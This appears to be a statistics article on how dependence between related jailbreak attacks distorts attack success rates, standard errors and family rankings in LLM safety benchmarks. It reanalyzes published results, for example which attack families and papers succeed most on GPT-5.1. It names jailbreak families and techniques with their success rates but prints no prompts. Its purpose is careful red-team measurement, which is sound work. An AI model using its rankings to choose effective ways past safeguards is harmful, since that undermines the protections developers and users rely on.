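Papers are the easiest unit to record and the least open to dispute. But many jailbreaks, such as those from bug bounty programs, have no paper, and clustering by paper treats each of these as unrelated to the rest. Research groups are a wider unit, which is useful when one team publishes several papers on the same idea, but it can be hard to assign a paper to one group when authors collaborate or change jobs.

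Clustering by mechanism can link attacks with nothing else in common, such as ciphers from different authors. But the clusters depend on the taxonomy. Giarrusso and colleagues compare their seven families with earlier schemes, including one with ten techniques in three families and another with ten patterns in five categories. Their taxonomy has three levels, so even an analyst who accepts it has to choose between broad families and narrower subcategories. Their labels can record several techniques for one attack, but putting such an attack into a single cluster requires a written rule, such as the one in the table. Two people can apply the rule separately, and the analyst can then check whether moving the attacks they disagree about changes the result.

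Attacks in different groups can share components. *JailbreakLens* (2024) split jailbreak prompts into sentences and sorted the sentences by function. One kind of component, a description of the character that the model should play, was frequent in all of the most common strategies. A defense against that component would weaken every attack that uses it, whatever its strategy label. Instead of assigning each attack to one cluster, an analyst can use such overlaps to compute a similarity score for each pair of attacks, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does.

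### Nested and crossed clusters

Clusters are nested when every small cluster lies entirely within a larger one. If each template appears in only one paper, templates are nested in papers. Clustering by paper then accounts for correlation within templates as well as within papers, because the robust formula allows any pattern of correlation inside a cluster.

Clusters are crossed when a paper can contain several templates and a template can appear in several papers. The constructed example below lists the ASRs (in percent) of eight attacks from four papers. The average ASR is 50%.

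| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 70 | 70 | – | – |
| Paper 2 | – | 60 | 40 | – |
| Paper 3 | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| Paper 4 | 60 | – | – | 40 |

Each attack shares its paper with one other attack and its template with a different one. Clustering by only paper or only template ignores the other connection. Merging all related attacks does not work either, because it puts all eight in one cluster and leaves no other cluster to compare it with. Template 2 connects papers 1 and 2, template 3 connects papers 2 and 3, and so on.

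The economists Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, solve this by combining three ordinary clustered variances:

two-way variance = variance clustered by paper + variance clustered by template − variance clustered by the combination of paper and template

In the last term, two attacks belong to the same cluster only if they share both a paper and a template. Subtracting this term prevents double counting, because the other two terms both include the squared residual of each attack and the product of residuals for any two attacks that share both. No two attacks in this example share both, so the last term is the variance for independent attacks.

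| Clustering | Sum of squared cluster residuals | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of paper and template | 2,000 | 31.3 | 5.6 |
| Paper | 3,200 | 50 | 7.1 |
| Template | 3,600 | 56.3 | 7.5 |
| Two-way | 3,200 + 3,600 − 2,000 = 4,800 | 75 | 8.7 |

Each variance is the sum of squares divided by 8². The two-way standard error is larger than either one-way standard error because attacks from the same paper tend to have similar ASRs, and so do attacks with the same template.

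These figures contain no correction for the small number of clusters. Multiplying each of the three variances by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters in that term, raises the two-way standard error to 10.3 points. With three degrees of freedom, the usual choice of one less than the smaller number of clusters, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 83%. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that even this procedure can be seriously unreliable when either grouping has few clusters.

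The formula subtracts a term, so it can also give a negative variance. If every paper and every template in the grid had one attack at 70% and one at 30%, the residuals would cancel within each paper and each template, and the two-way variance would be −50. In the 2008 version of their article, Cameron and colleagues write that this is infrequent and mainly happens when there are very few clusters and no real need for a second grouping. They suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors instead.

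MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024) point out in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering* that a variance can also be positive but far too small, so they always use the largest of the three standard errors (paper, template and two-way). In their simulations, this rule often worked much better than existing methods when they combined it with jackknife versions of the variances. It would not help in the extreme case above, where both one-way variances are zero. The standard error for independent attacks, about 7 points, would be a better guide there.

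The approach extends to more than two groupings. An analyst with data on individual trials can add requests as a third. The formula then adds the variances for papers, templates and requests, subtracts those for the three pairs, and adds back the one for trials that share all three. The approach suits averages and regressions with fixed weights, but Cameron and colleagues caution that it may be difficult to adapt to models whose weights depend on random effects. Williams and colleagues describe the same gap in the theory for multilevel models.

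### Attacks that descend from other attacks

Ordinary clustering treats two prompts as either related or unrelated. But copied prompts are related by degrees, since a copy of a copy usually differs more from the original than the first copy does. Biologists handle degrees of relatedness with phylogenetic meta-analysis, in which the correlation between two species depends on their positions in a family tree.

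Cinar, Nakagawa and Viechtbauer (2022), in *Phylogenetic multilevel meta-analysis*, studied a model that extends the three-level one with two deviations for each species. One is independent of all other species. The other is inherited, and for two species its correlation is

correlation = 1 − distance back to their latest common ancestor

where the distance from the root of the tree to the present is 1. Species that separated recently have a correlation near 1, and species that separated at the root have a correlation of 0.

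Suppose all differences between three attacks, X, Y and Z, are inherited. X and Y separated recently, at a distance of 0.2, so their correlation is 0.8. Z separated from both at a distance of 0.8, so its correlation with each is 0.2. The average of the three is then as precise as the average of 1.7 independent attacks. This effective number would be 2 if only X and Y were clustered, with a correlation of 0.8, and 1.2 if all three were clustered with that correlation. Using the tree avoids having to choose between those two groupings.

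Cinar and colleagues tested the model in simulations with 158 sets of conditions. All the models they compared estimated the average with little or no bias, but a simple random-effects model that ignored studies and species had false positive rates as high as 91%. The full model's confidence intervals contained the true average close to 95% of the time in most conditions, and somewhat less often in others. Using the full model when the data did not require it made the intervals only slightly wider.

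They also reanalyzed 1,828 results from 457 studies of whether animals choose mates of similar size. The standard error of the average was 0.007 with the simple model, 0.015 after adding a deviation for each study, 0.020 after also adding independent deviations for the 341 species, and 0.130 after adding the species' family tree. The average rose from 0.24 to 0.37. Clustering by study would therefore have missed most of the uncertainty, which came from shared ancestry.

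No one appears to have applied phylogenetic meta-analysis to jailbreaks. The main obstacle is the lack of a reliable tree showing which prompts were derived from which. *Do Anything Now* tracked communities of similar prompts over time and found that the first prompt of one community appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and that variants spread to other forums about a month later. Such dates show the order in which prompts appeared, but not which earlier prompt the author of a later one copied. Some intermediate versions may also be missing from public collections, because some Discord users asked others not to share prompts publicly.

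Security researchers have built family trees of malware, which people also copy and modify. *MalTree* (2026) inferred one for 103,883 samples. It placed two members of the Mirai botnet's lineage as parent and child, and an 82% overlap in the functions they import and export confirmed that one reused the other's code. Other relatives had little overlap for technical reasons, though the names of some functions showed that they were related. A tree of jailbreaks based on textual similarity could likewise miss relatives, for instance after someone translates a prompt.

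Jailbreaks also differ from species in that an attacker can combine parts of two prompts. A tree allows each attack only one parent, so assigning the combined prompt to the closer one loses its connection to the other. Most benchmarks are also small. Cinar and colleagues advise against the full model when the average correlation between species is below about 0.2, because it then separates inherited from independent differences poorly. In the twelve-attack example, 15 of the 66 pairs share a template, so even a correlation of 0.8 within the template would give an average of 0.18 if the other pairs were uncorrelated. A tree therefore seems most promising for large collections of prompts with a documented history.

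### Clustering prompts by their text

Assigning attacks to clusters by hand is slow and partly subjective. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) instead clusters prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The paper clusters individual prompts rather than whole attacks, but the same procedure could group attack templates.

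They first checked whether prompts form clusters, using the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for strongly clustered ones. The statistic was between 0.61 and 0.90 for all 15 sets of prompts, including three from HarmBench and four from Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities.

Their Bayesian model does not need to know the number of clusters in advance. It works as follows:

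1. Draw a number of clusters from a prior whose average is about half the number of prompts.
2. Merge the most similar prompts until that number of clusters remains.
3. Give each cluster a single success rate. All rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely beforehand, and the cluster's results update them.
4. Average the success rates of the clusters, with equal weights.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times, and give more weight to numbers of clusters that make the observed results more probable.

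Llewellyn and colleagues applied the model to the four Garak sets, which contain 36 to 64 prompts each. They ran every set 25 times on two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. They compared the number of prompts with the inferred number of clusters and concluded that current methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, 58 prompts would count as about ten independent samples.

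On three of the sets, clustering by sentence embeddings changed the average success rate by no more than three points. The exception was AnsiRaw, which tests whether a model outputs certain control codes. The table shows its success rates, with 95% confidence intervals or the model's credible intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mamba-2.8B (%) | Pythia-2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average over prompts | 31 (22–40) | 21 (13–28) |
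| Clusters from sentence embeddings | 26 (24–28) | 24 (24–24) |
| Clusters from word frequencies | 25 (25–26) | 24 (24–25) |
| Clusters that people labeled | 20 (20–20) | 23 (23–24) |

The choice of clusters can change which of two models looks safer. In the ordinary average, attacks succeed on Mamba 10 points more often than on Pythia. The difference falls to 2 points when the attacks are clustered by embeddings, and when they are clustered by human labels, attacks succeed 3 points more often on Pythia.

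Much of the change in the new figures, which Llewellyn and colleagues describe as corrected, comes from switching to an equal-cluster average. That switch is a correction only for someone who wants to know about a typical cluster.

#### Why the intervals become narrower

Accounting for dependence normally widens intervals, but most of the model's intervals for AnsiRaw are only a point or two wide, compared with 15 to 18 points for the ordinary intervals. There are two reasons for this.

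First, the model averages over the clusters that are present. It accounts for uncertainty in each cluster's success rate, but not in which clusters the benchmark contains. Suppose a benchmark has ten clusters of 145 trials each, with a success rate of 0% in five clusters and 50% in the other five. If we count only random variation in the trials, the average of 25% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If we treat the ten clusters as a random sample from a larger population, the standard error is 8.3 points, because another sample could contain more or fewer vulnerable clusters.

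The model also assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. With 25 trials per prompt, it treats a cluster of six prompts as 150 independent observations of one rate. If the prompts' success rates differ, the trials contain less information about the cluster than 150 independent observations would. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

The narrow intervals are therefore reasonable only for statements about these particular clusters, and only if the assumption of equal rates holds. They also reflect little of the uncertainty about the clusters, since the model considers different numbers of clusters but only one clustering for each number. For Mamba, the interval with human labels does not overlap with those for the two automatic methods.

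#### Does similar text mean similar results?

The method relies on similar prompts having similar success rates. Llewellyn and colleagues tested this by leaving out a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicting their results from the others. Clustering reduced the average prediction error by 73% for AnsiRaw on Mamba, but by only 4% for a set of translation prompts on the same model. They gave each fifth a similar mix of the human-labeled clusters, so the test shows how well the method predicts results for new prompts from familiar clusters but gives little evidence about prompts from new clusters.

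Human labels are also an imperfect standard. For AnsiRaw, clusters based on word frequencies predicted the results better than human labels did on both language models.

Text similarity can be a poor guide to which attacks belong in the same cluster. Two ciphers may produce completely different strings and still fail against the same defense, while a small change of wording can get a prompt past a filter that blocks the original. Two unrelated attacks may also look similar in embeddings of the complete prompts because they contain the same request. Removing the request before computing the embeddings should help.

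A benchmark's developers can check whether textually similar attacks have similar attack success rates (ASRs) by comparing textual similarity with the difference in ASR for every pair of attacks. However, they should not form clusters from the same ASRs they are about to analyze, because grouping attacks with similar results guarantees a high intraclass correlation even if the attacks are unrelated. Clustering on results from other target models would be safer.

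### Coarse or fine clusters

When one grouping is nested in another, the choice is between fine clusters, such as templates, and coarse ones, such as mechanisms. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* how either choice can go wrong. If clusters are too fine, the standard error leaves out correlations between related clusters and is usually too small. Adding more attacks to the same coarse clusters makes this problem worse. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) cites simulations in which false positive rates reached ten times their intended level. If clusters are too coarse, the standard error formula has to estimate correlations that are really zero, which makes confidence intervals unnecessarily wide. With few coarse clusters, it can also produce too many false positives.

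The twelve-attack example shows both problems. The standard errors and intervals in the table are for the equal-attack average of 59.2%, which does not depend on the grouping.

| Grouping | Clusters | Equal-cluster average (%) | Uncorrected standard error | CR2 standard error | 95% interval, points to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack separate | 12 | 59.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 14 |
| Template and separate papers | 7 | 44.3 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 49 |
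| Family | 2 | 54.4 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 172 |

Moving from seven clusters to two lowers the standard error, even though it allows for more dependence. The template's attacks lie far above the average and the other two attacks in family A lie below it, so their residuals partly cancel when they share a cluster. The interval still becomes much wider because two clusters leave only one degree of freedom, but someone who looked only at the uncorrected standard error would miss this.

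MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two common rules of thumb. The first is to use the coarsest feasible clusters, which they consider dangerous when the clusters are few or differ greatly in size. The second is to use whichever grouping gives the largest standard error, which in the example is the seven clusters. This rule is less likely to produce false positives, but it can make intervals wider than necessary.

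*Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) proposes formal tests that compare the variance under fine clustering with the variance under coarser clustering. An analyst with several possible levels can apply them in sequence without increasing the overall risk of a false positive. The randomization test from 2021 works with few coarse clusters but needs many observations in each fine cluster, so it suits data on individual trials better than a table of ASRs in which most templates have a single attack.

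A small benchmark may have too little data for a test to detect a difference, so finding none does not prove that fine clusters are adequate. MacKinnon and colleagues add that using a test to choose the clusters leads to too many false positives whenever the test misses real dependence between the fine clusters.

It is therefore better to choose a main grouping before looking at the results, and then to repeat the analysis with others. For a jailbreak benchmark, the alternatives should normally include papers, templates and mechanisms, plus two-way clustering by paper and template if the two are crossed. The comparison should include the averages as well as the standard errors if the weights depend on the clusters. If a conclusion holds under every plausible grouping, readers can accept it without agreeing on what a cluster is. If it holds under only some, like the ranking of Mamba and Pythia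 on AnsiRaw, the report should name those groupings.

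## How does clustering change conclusions about attack families?

Many benchmarks group attacks into families and report which family succeeds most often. Companies may act on these rankings. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 language models, recommends publishing each strategy family's attack success rate with every model release, and deploying a model only if it has not become more vulnerable to the top three attack procedures.

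A family average is less robust than an average over the whole benchmark because it includes fewer attacks, sometimes from only a handful of papers. A single cluster can therefore determine which family ranks first.

### Family A against family B

In the twelve-attack example, family A has an average ASR of 68.8% and family B averages 40%. If all twelve attacks were independent, the 28.8-point gap would have a standard error of 8.8 points. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so most readers would conclude that family A's mechanism works better.

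| Analysis | Gap (points) | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attacks | 28.8 | 8.8 | 10 | 0.008 |
| Clusters, CR2 correction | 28.8 | 18.6 | 4.3 | 0.19 |
| Each cluster weighted equally | 10 | 15.9 | 2.4 | 0.59 |

The CR2 correction leaves the gap unchanged but more than doubles its standard error. Almost all of the increase comes from family A, where six of the eight attacks were made from one template. Family B's standard error stays at 4.6 points because each of its attacks is its own cluster. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −22 to 79 points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either family.

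When each cluster gets equal weight, the gap is only 10 points. This weighting compares a typical template or paper in family A with a typical one in family B.

Even the p-value of 0.19 is probably too low. Some researchers treat four degrees of freedom as a strict minimum for robust results, and the meta-analysis *Does acute cannabidiol (CBD) use impair performance?* does not interpret results below it. The comparison of A and B has 4.3, just above that minimum. But that figure assumes that single attacks vary equally in both families, in which case family B would contribute two thirds of the gap's variance. In the data, family A contributes 94% of it. With the observed shares, the degrees of freedom fall to about 1.5 and the p-value rises to about 0.3.

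### Comparing mechanisms requires replication within each one

Clustering by family doesn't work for a comparison between families, even though the attacks in a family share a mechanism. The regression measures residuals from each family's own average, so the residuals in a family always add up to zero. With one cluster per family, the uncorrected robust standard error is therefore exactly zero, whatever the data, and CR2 can't correct it because it would have to divide zero by zero.

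The analysis fails here because it has no replication. Researchers replicate something to find out how much the results vary by chance, and the thing they repeat is the unit of replication. To learn whether one mechanism works better than another, they need several independent attempts at using each mechanism, such as attacks from different papers. If a mechanism appears in only one template, nobody can tell whether its success comes from the mechanism or from that template.

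An analysis can compare mechanisms or use them as the unit of replication, but it can't do both. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* compared attack strategies, including role play and refusal suppression, by giving each one a fixed effect in its statistical model. Prompts and participants had random effects, so they provided the replication.

Attack mechanisms can serve as replicates when the question is about something other than the mechanisms themselves. If a developer wants to know whether a new training method protects a model against jailbreaks of all kinds, each mechanism is one test of the method, and the developer needs many mechanisms. But the developer can't tell from the result which mechanism is the most dangerous.

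### The families in Jailbreak Foundry

Fang and colleagues designed Jailbreak Foundry to keep up with new attacks automatically. One AI agent turns a paper into a detailed plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. Using this system, Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers, eight of them without official code. The reproduced ASRs are on average only 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but the differences for single attacks range from −16 to +20 points.

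These attacks were run on the ten target models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so some had many more attempts than others.

Each attack belongs to two families. Its search family describes how it finds a prompt:

- Single-pass attacks construct one prompt.
- Sampling attacks generate several independent variants.
- Stateful attacks adapt over several attempts without using the target's responses.
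- Victim-in-the-loop attacks do use those responses.

An attack's carrier family describes how the prompt presents the request. The next table combines Fang and colleagues' published counts and averages with the number of papers each family comes from.

| Family | Attacks | Papers | Average ASR over ten targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search* | | | |
| Single-pass | 16 | 13 | between 49.4 and 60.3 |
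| Sampling | 5 | 4 | between 49.4 and 60.3 |
| Stateful | 3 | 3 | 49.4 |
| Victim-in-the-loop | 6 | 6 | 60.3 |
| *Carrier* | | | |
| Linguistic reframing | 3 | 3 | 39.3 |
| Contextual wrappers | 11 | 10 | 60.1 |
| Formal wrappers | 3 | 3 | 66.0 |
| Obfuscation | 11 | 8 | between 39.3 and 60.1 |
| Multi-strategy | 2 | 2 | between 39.3 and 60.1 |

Four papers contribute two attacks each and the other 22 contribute one. This overlap has little effect on an average over the whole collection. Even if two attacks from the same paper always had identical ASRs, the effective sample size would be 23.7, compared with 30 for independent attacks. The overlap can matter more within a family, since two attacks from the same paper make up 40% of a family of five.

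### How one paper reverses the ranking on GPT-5.1

Fang and colleagues conclude that the best search family depends on the target model. On GPT-4, victim-in-the-loop attacks succeed 71.5% of the time and sampling attacks 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, sampling attacks do better, at 50.9% against 26.8%. Fang and colleagues suggest that some models are more vulnerable to many separate tries than to gradual optimization.

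Their paper presents the full results for 30 attacks and ten targets as a heat map, but the text gives enough individual ASRs to examine this reversal. Two of the five sampling attacks, JAIL-CON-CIT and JAIL-CON-CVT, come from one paper and reach 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. Since all five average 50.9%, the other three must average (5 × 50.9 − 94 − 90) / 3 = 23.5%.

| Treatment of the JAIL-CON paper | Sampling (%) | Victim-in-the-loop (%) | Gap (points) |
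|---|---|---|---|
| Two attacks out of five (published) | 50.9 | 26.8 | 24.1 |
| One paper out of four | 40.6 | 26.8 | 13.8 |
| Left out | 23.5 | 26.8 | −3.3 |

The victim-in-the-loop average is the same in every row because its six attacks come from six different papers. Victim-in-the-loop attacks lead on GPT-4, and without JAIL-CON they also lead narrowly on GPT-5.1. Leaving JAIL-CON out on GPT-4 as well would change the order there only if the ASRs of its two attacks added up to less than 10.5 points, which would mean both almost always failed.

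The published numbers also set a lower limit on the standard error. The three remaining sampling attacks vary least if each has an ASR of 23.5%. One victim-in-the-loop attack, TAP, has an ASR of 0% on GPT-5.1, and the other five vary least if each has an ASR of 32.2%. With this minimal variation, the 24.1-point gap has an ordinary standard error of 17.6 points and a CR2 standard error of 24.3 points. The gap is therefore not statistically significant even if all eleven attacks are independent, and clustering weakens the evidence further.

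The published averages still correctly describe the attacks tested. OpenAI, which developed GPT-5.1, can also learn from them that the JAIL-CON attacks work, whichever family they belong to. The evidence is too weak only for the more general claim that GPT-5.1 is especially vulnerable to sampling.

### Three formal wrappers on ten models

Formal wrappers, which express a request as code, a query or an equation, have the highest average attack success rate (ASR) of any carrier family, at 66.0% compared with 60.1% for contextual wrappers. That average is based on 30 ASRs, but they come from only three attacks (AIR, QueryAttack and EquaCode), each run on ten targets.

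If the conclusion concerns these ten targets, the variance of a family's average is

variance = (variance between attacks + interaction variance / number of targets) / number of attacks

The variance between attacks measures how much their general strength differs, and the interaction variance measures how much an attack's relative strength changes from target to target. Testing more targets reduces only the uncertainty due to the interaction.

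The paper gives a rough idea of these variances. Averaged over the ten targets, the attacks' ASRs span at least about 35% to 82%. For 30 attacks drawn from a normal distribution, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 12 points. The average of three formal wrappers then has a standard error of 6.9 points. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 20 points, testing a hundred targets instead of ten would lower the standard error only to 6.0, while adding three formal wrappers from new papers would lower it to 4.9. An analyst who treated the original three wrappers' 30 ASRs, one for each wrapper on each target, as independent would get a standard error of 4.1.

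Under the same assumptions, the 5.9-point gap between formal and contextual wrappers has a standard error of about 8 points. The published ranking is therefore weak evidence that the next formal wrapper will do better than the next contextual one.

Families with only three attacks have the highest and lowest averages among carriers, and the lowest among search families. This may be due to chance, since small groups have more variable averages and often end up at both ends of a ranking. The low average for linguistic reframing is harder to attribute to chance because it is 20.8 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, below the average for contextual wrappers.

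Another difficulty is that all three formal-wrapper attacks are single-pass, while five of the six victim-in-the-loop attacks use contextual wrappers. A difference between formal and contextual wrappers may therefore partly be a difference between search methods. Comparing the two types among single-pass attacks alone would avoid this, but it would leave only three papers on each side.

#### How many papers a comparison needs

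A standard formula gives the number of independent papers that each family needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level:

papers per family ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / gap)²

If the papers' average ASRs within a family have a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a gap of 5.9 points between two families takes about 65 papers per family. Detecting a gap of 20.8 points takes five or six per family, or slightly more if the analysis allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation.

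Comparing attack families on a single target takes more papers because ASRs vary more there. The ASRs of sampling attacks on GPT-5.1 have a standard deviation of at least 37 points. Even if the standard deviation were only 30 points in both families, detecting a gap of 24.1 points would take about 24 papers per family.

*Meta-regression with categorical moderators and dependent effect sizes*, a simulation study, notes that meta-analytic comparisons between categories are often underpowered and that studies are often spread very unevenly across the categories. Both problems apply to Jailbreak Foundry. Whenever a paper contributes two attacks, both belong to the same search family and the same carrier family, so families can't be compared within a single paper.

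### A case where clustering changes little

Fang and colleagues also list each reproduced attack's ASR under the conditions of its original paper. These ASRs come from different target models and judges, so they are unsuitable for ranking families. They do allow a complete calculation for the two largest carrier families, where clustering by paper makes almost no difference.

| | Obfuscation | Contextual wrappers |
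|---|---|---|
| Average, attacks weighted equally (%) | 86.4 | 81.3 |
| Average, papers weighted equally (%) | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Ordinary standard error | 2.85 | 5.3 |
| Clustered by paper, simple correction (CR1) | 2.88 | 5.7 |
| Clustered by paper, CR2 | 2.94 | 5.8 |

The obfuscation family contains three pairs of attacks, each from a single paper, which could have increased the family's standard error by almost a quarter. Both WordGame attacks are above the family's average, at 95.7% and 93.0%, but the SATA pair (88.0% and 64.4%) and the JAIL-CON pair (78.1% and 90.6%) each have one attack above the average and one below. WordGame's positive product of residuals therefore roughly cancels the negative products from the other two pairs. The small remaining increase in the standard error comes entirely from the correction for having only eight clusters.

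Only two of the eleven contextual wrappers come from the same paper. They score 100% and 96%, both well above the average, so clustering by paper increases the standard error, but a single pair can't increase it much.

The JAIL-CON attacks are on opposite sides of their family's average in this table, but far above it on GPT-5.1. So attacks from the same paper can be closely related on one target and hardly related on another. Benchmark developers should recalculate the clustered standard error for each target instead of using one design effect for all of them.

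### Leaving out one paper at a time

An analyst can find out whether a conclusion depends on one paper by removing each paper in turn and repeating the analysis. The calculation is simple for an average with equal weights:

change in average = [m / (n − m)] × (average of all attacks − average of the omitted attacks)

where the omitted paper has m of the family's n attacks. For JAIL-CON on GPT-5.1, this gives 2/3 × (50.9 − 92) = −27.4 points. The formula shows that a paper matters most when it has a large share of the attacks and its results are unusual.

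*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* provides software that measures the leverage and influence of each cluster in a regression. Leverage depends on the design of the data and helps identify datasets where clustered standard errors may be unreliable. For a plain average, a cluster's leverage is its share of the attacks, so the template in family A has a leverage of 75%. Influence is how much the estimate changes when the analyst omits the cluster.

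The table applies the check to the gap between families A and B.

| Omitted cluster | Gap between A and B (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| Template in family A (six attacks) | −5 |
| Attack A7 | 32.9 |
| Attack A8 | 34.3 |
| Attack B1 | 25.4 |
| Attack B2 | 27.1 |
| Attack B3 | 30.4 |
| Attack B4 | 32.1 |

Omitting any single attack from a separate paper leaves a gap of at least 25 points, but omitting all six variants of the template reverses the gap's sign. Removing one attack at a time would have missed this, because at least five of the variants would always have remained.

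The check can also strengthen a conclusion. Fang and colleagues report that formal wrappers are much more effective than obfuscation on GPT-5.1, averaging 65.2% against 26.0%. Without the JAIL-CON attacks, the obfuscation average falls to 11.3%, and the gap grows from 39 to 54 points. Leaving out a formal wrapper does not remove the gap. No attack exceeds 94% on GPT-5.1, so any two of the three formal wrappers average at least 50.8%. Three attacks are a small sample, but the result does not depend on a single paper.

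Some papers contribute only one attack but have a large effect on the average ASR. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has an average ASR of 9.1% over the 30 attacks. Mousetrap (82%) and RTS (51.1%) account for almost half of that average, and without them it would be 5.0%. These two attacks come from different papers, so clustering by paper would not combine them.

If removing one paper changes a result, the analyst should report the result with and without that paper. The result is not necessarily wrong, and the paper's influence is not a reason to delete its data. A stable result doesn't prove that the remaining attacks are independent. If two papers use the same template, removing either one leaves the other in place, so it is worth repeating the check by removing all attacks that use a given template, across every paper.

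### Comparing many families at once

Jailbreak Foundry has four search families and five carrier families, which give 16 pairwise comparisons within the two groups (six and ten) for each target, or 160 across ten targets. If no family really differed from any other, about eight of these comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level, on average.

Picking the family with the highest average causes a similar problem. Suppose five families are equally effective and each average has a standard error of 5 points. The highest average will then typically be almost 6 points too high and about 3 points above the next.

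Researchers in other fields have standard methods for this. *Effects of polyphenol-rich interventions on the time-course of muscle recovery*, a meta-analysis in sports science, compares results from five periods after exercise. It first estimates an average for each period, with CR2 standard errors clustered by study. It then tests jointly whether the five averages differ. Finally, it compares all pairs of periods and adjusts the p-values with the Holm method.

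The Holm method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, tests each in turn, and stops at the first one that fails. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. If A and B were two of five families, their uncorrected p-value of 0.008 would fail even if it were the smallest of the ten. The gap between linguistic reframing and contextual wrappers in Jailbreak Foundry would also fail, because it is about 2.6 standard errors, and a p-value of 0.005 with 25 degrees of freedom requires about 3.1.

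Holm's method works even when the comparisons are related, as they are in a benchmark that runs the same attacks on every target. If formal wrappers lead on ten targets in such a benchmark, those results are not ten independent confirmations. But the method assumes that each p-value is valid by itself. If an analyst ignores clustering, the p-values are too small, and Holm's method does not correct that error.

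Some researchers exclude small categories. *Maltodextrin-Based Carbohydrate Oral Rinsing and Exercise Performance* includes a sensitivity analysis that drops groups with fewer than four studies. Applied to papers in Jailbreak Foundry, this rule would remove stateful attacks, linguistic reframing, formal wrappers and multi-strategy attacks, and leave only contextual wrappers and obfuscation among the carriers. A strict cutoff loses information about families that may matter in practice, so it is better to report the small families with their wide intervals and leave them out of the ranking.

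### When the judge reverses the ranking

A ranking of families can also change while the attacks stay the same. In October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests and three ways of judging success. The first, keyword matching, counted a response as successful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The second, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored how risky the response was. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, assessed whether the response refused the request and how specific and convincing it was.

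| Attack | Keyword matching (%) | Trained classifier (%) | Qwen3 judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context attack | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

Attacks in low-resource languages (languages with little training data) rank first under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the Qwen3 judge. Persuasive prompts rank seventh under keyword matching and first under the Qwen3 judge. Across all eight attacks, the rank correlation between keyword matching and the Qwen3 judge is about −0.46, so attacks that rank high under one tend to rank low under the other.

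Reading the responses explains part of the difference. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses the selection procedure picked for the low-resource attack only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase but gives no harmful help either. The trained classifier also gave many of the low-resource responses high scores. The study did not check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels, so it does not show that this judge's ranking is correct.

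Clustering cannot correct this kind of error. A judge that wrongly counts translations as successes may do so for every attack in the family, whichever paper the attack comes from. The error does not appear in the residuals, just as the effect of an easy list of requests does not. Adding more translation attacks would only make the inflated average look more precise. Using one judge for all attacks, as Jailbreak Foundry does, keeps the procedure constant, but the judge could still score one family's responses too generously. The developers need to check a sample of judgments from each family.

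The number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack led DeepInception by 64% to 32% when rewriting could use up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When the researchers limited both to five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. However, they also reduced rewriting from five parallel searches to one, which may explain part of the change. They did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

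Search families differ in their number of attempts almost by definition, because a single-pass attack constructs one prompt while sampling and victim-in-the-loop attacks try many. Jailbreak Foundry keeps each attack's original settings, so the gap between search families combines the effect of the search method with the effect of having more tries. Comparing the families at several fixed numbers of attempts would help to separate the two effects.

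## How does clustering change counts of attacks above a threshold?

Some benchmarks count the attacks that pass a threshold, such as an attack success rate (ASR) of 75%. This count is easy to understand, but related attacks can affect it even more than they affect an average. When a template's success rate is close to the threshold, a small difference in that rate may determine whether all of its variants are counted or none are.

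In the twelve-attack example, six attacks pass a threshold of 60%. All six come from the same template, so half of the attacks pass but only one of the seven clusters does.

Counting clusters above a threshold requires a rule for clusters with attacks on both sides of it. At a threshold of 80%, four of the six template attacks pass. The template cluster passes if the rule requires its best attack or its average to reach 80%, but fails if the rule requires all six attacks to reach it. Judging clusters by their best attack favors large ones, because they have more chances to pass.

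### The same expected count, but a wider spread

The expected number of attacks above the threshold is the sum of each attack's chance of passing it, so dependence does not change it. If six variants of a template each have a 50% chance of passing, the expected count is three whether they pass independently or all pass or fail together.

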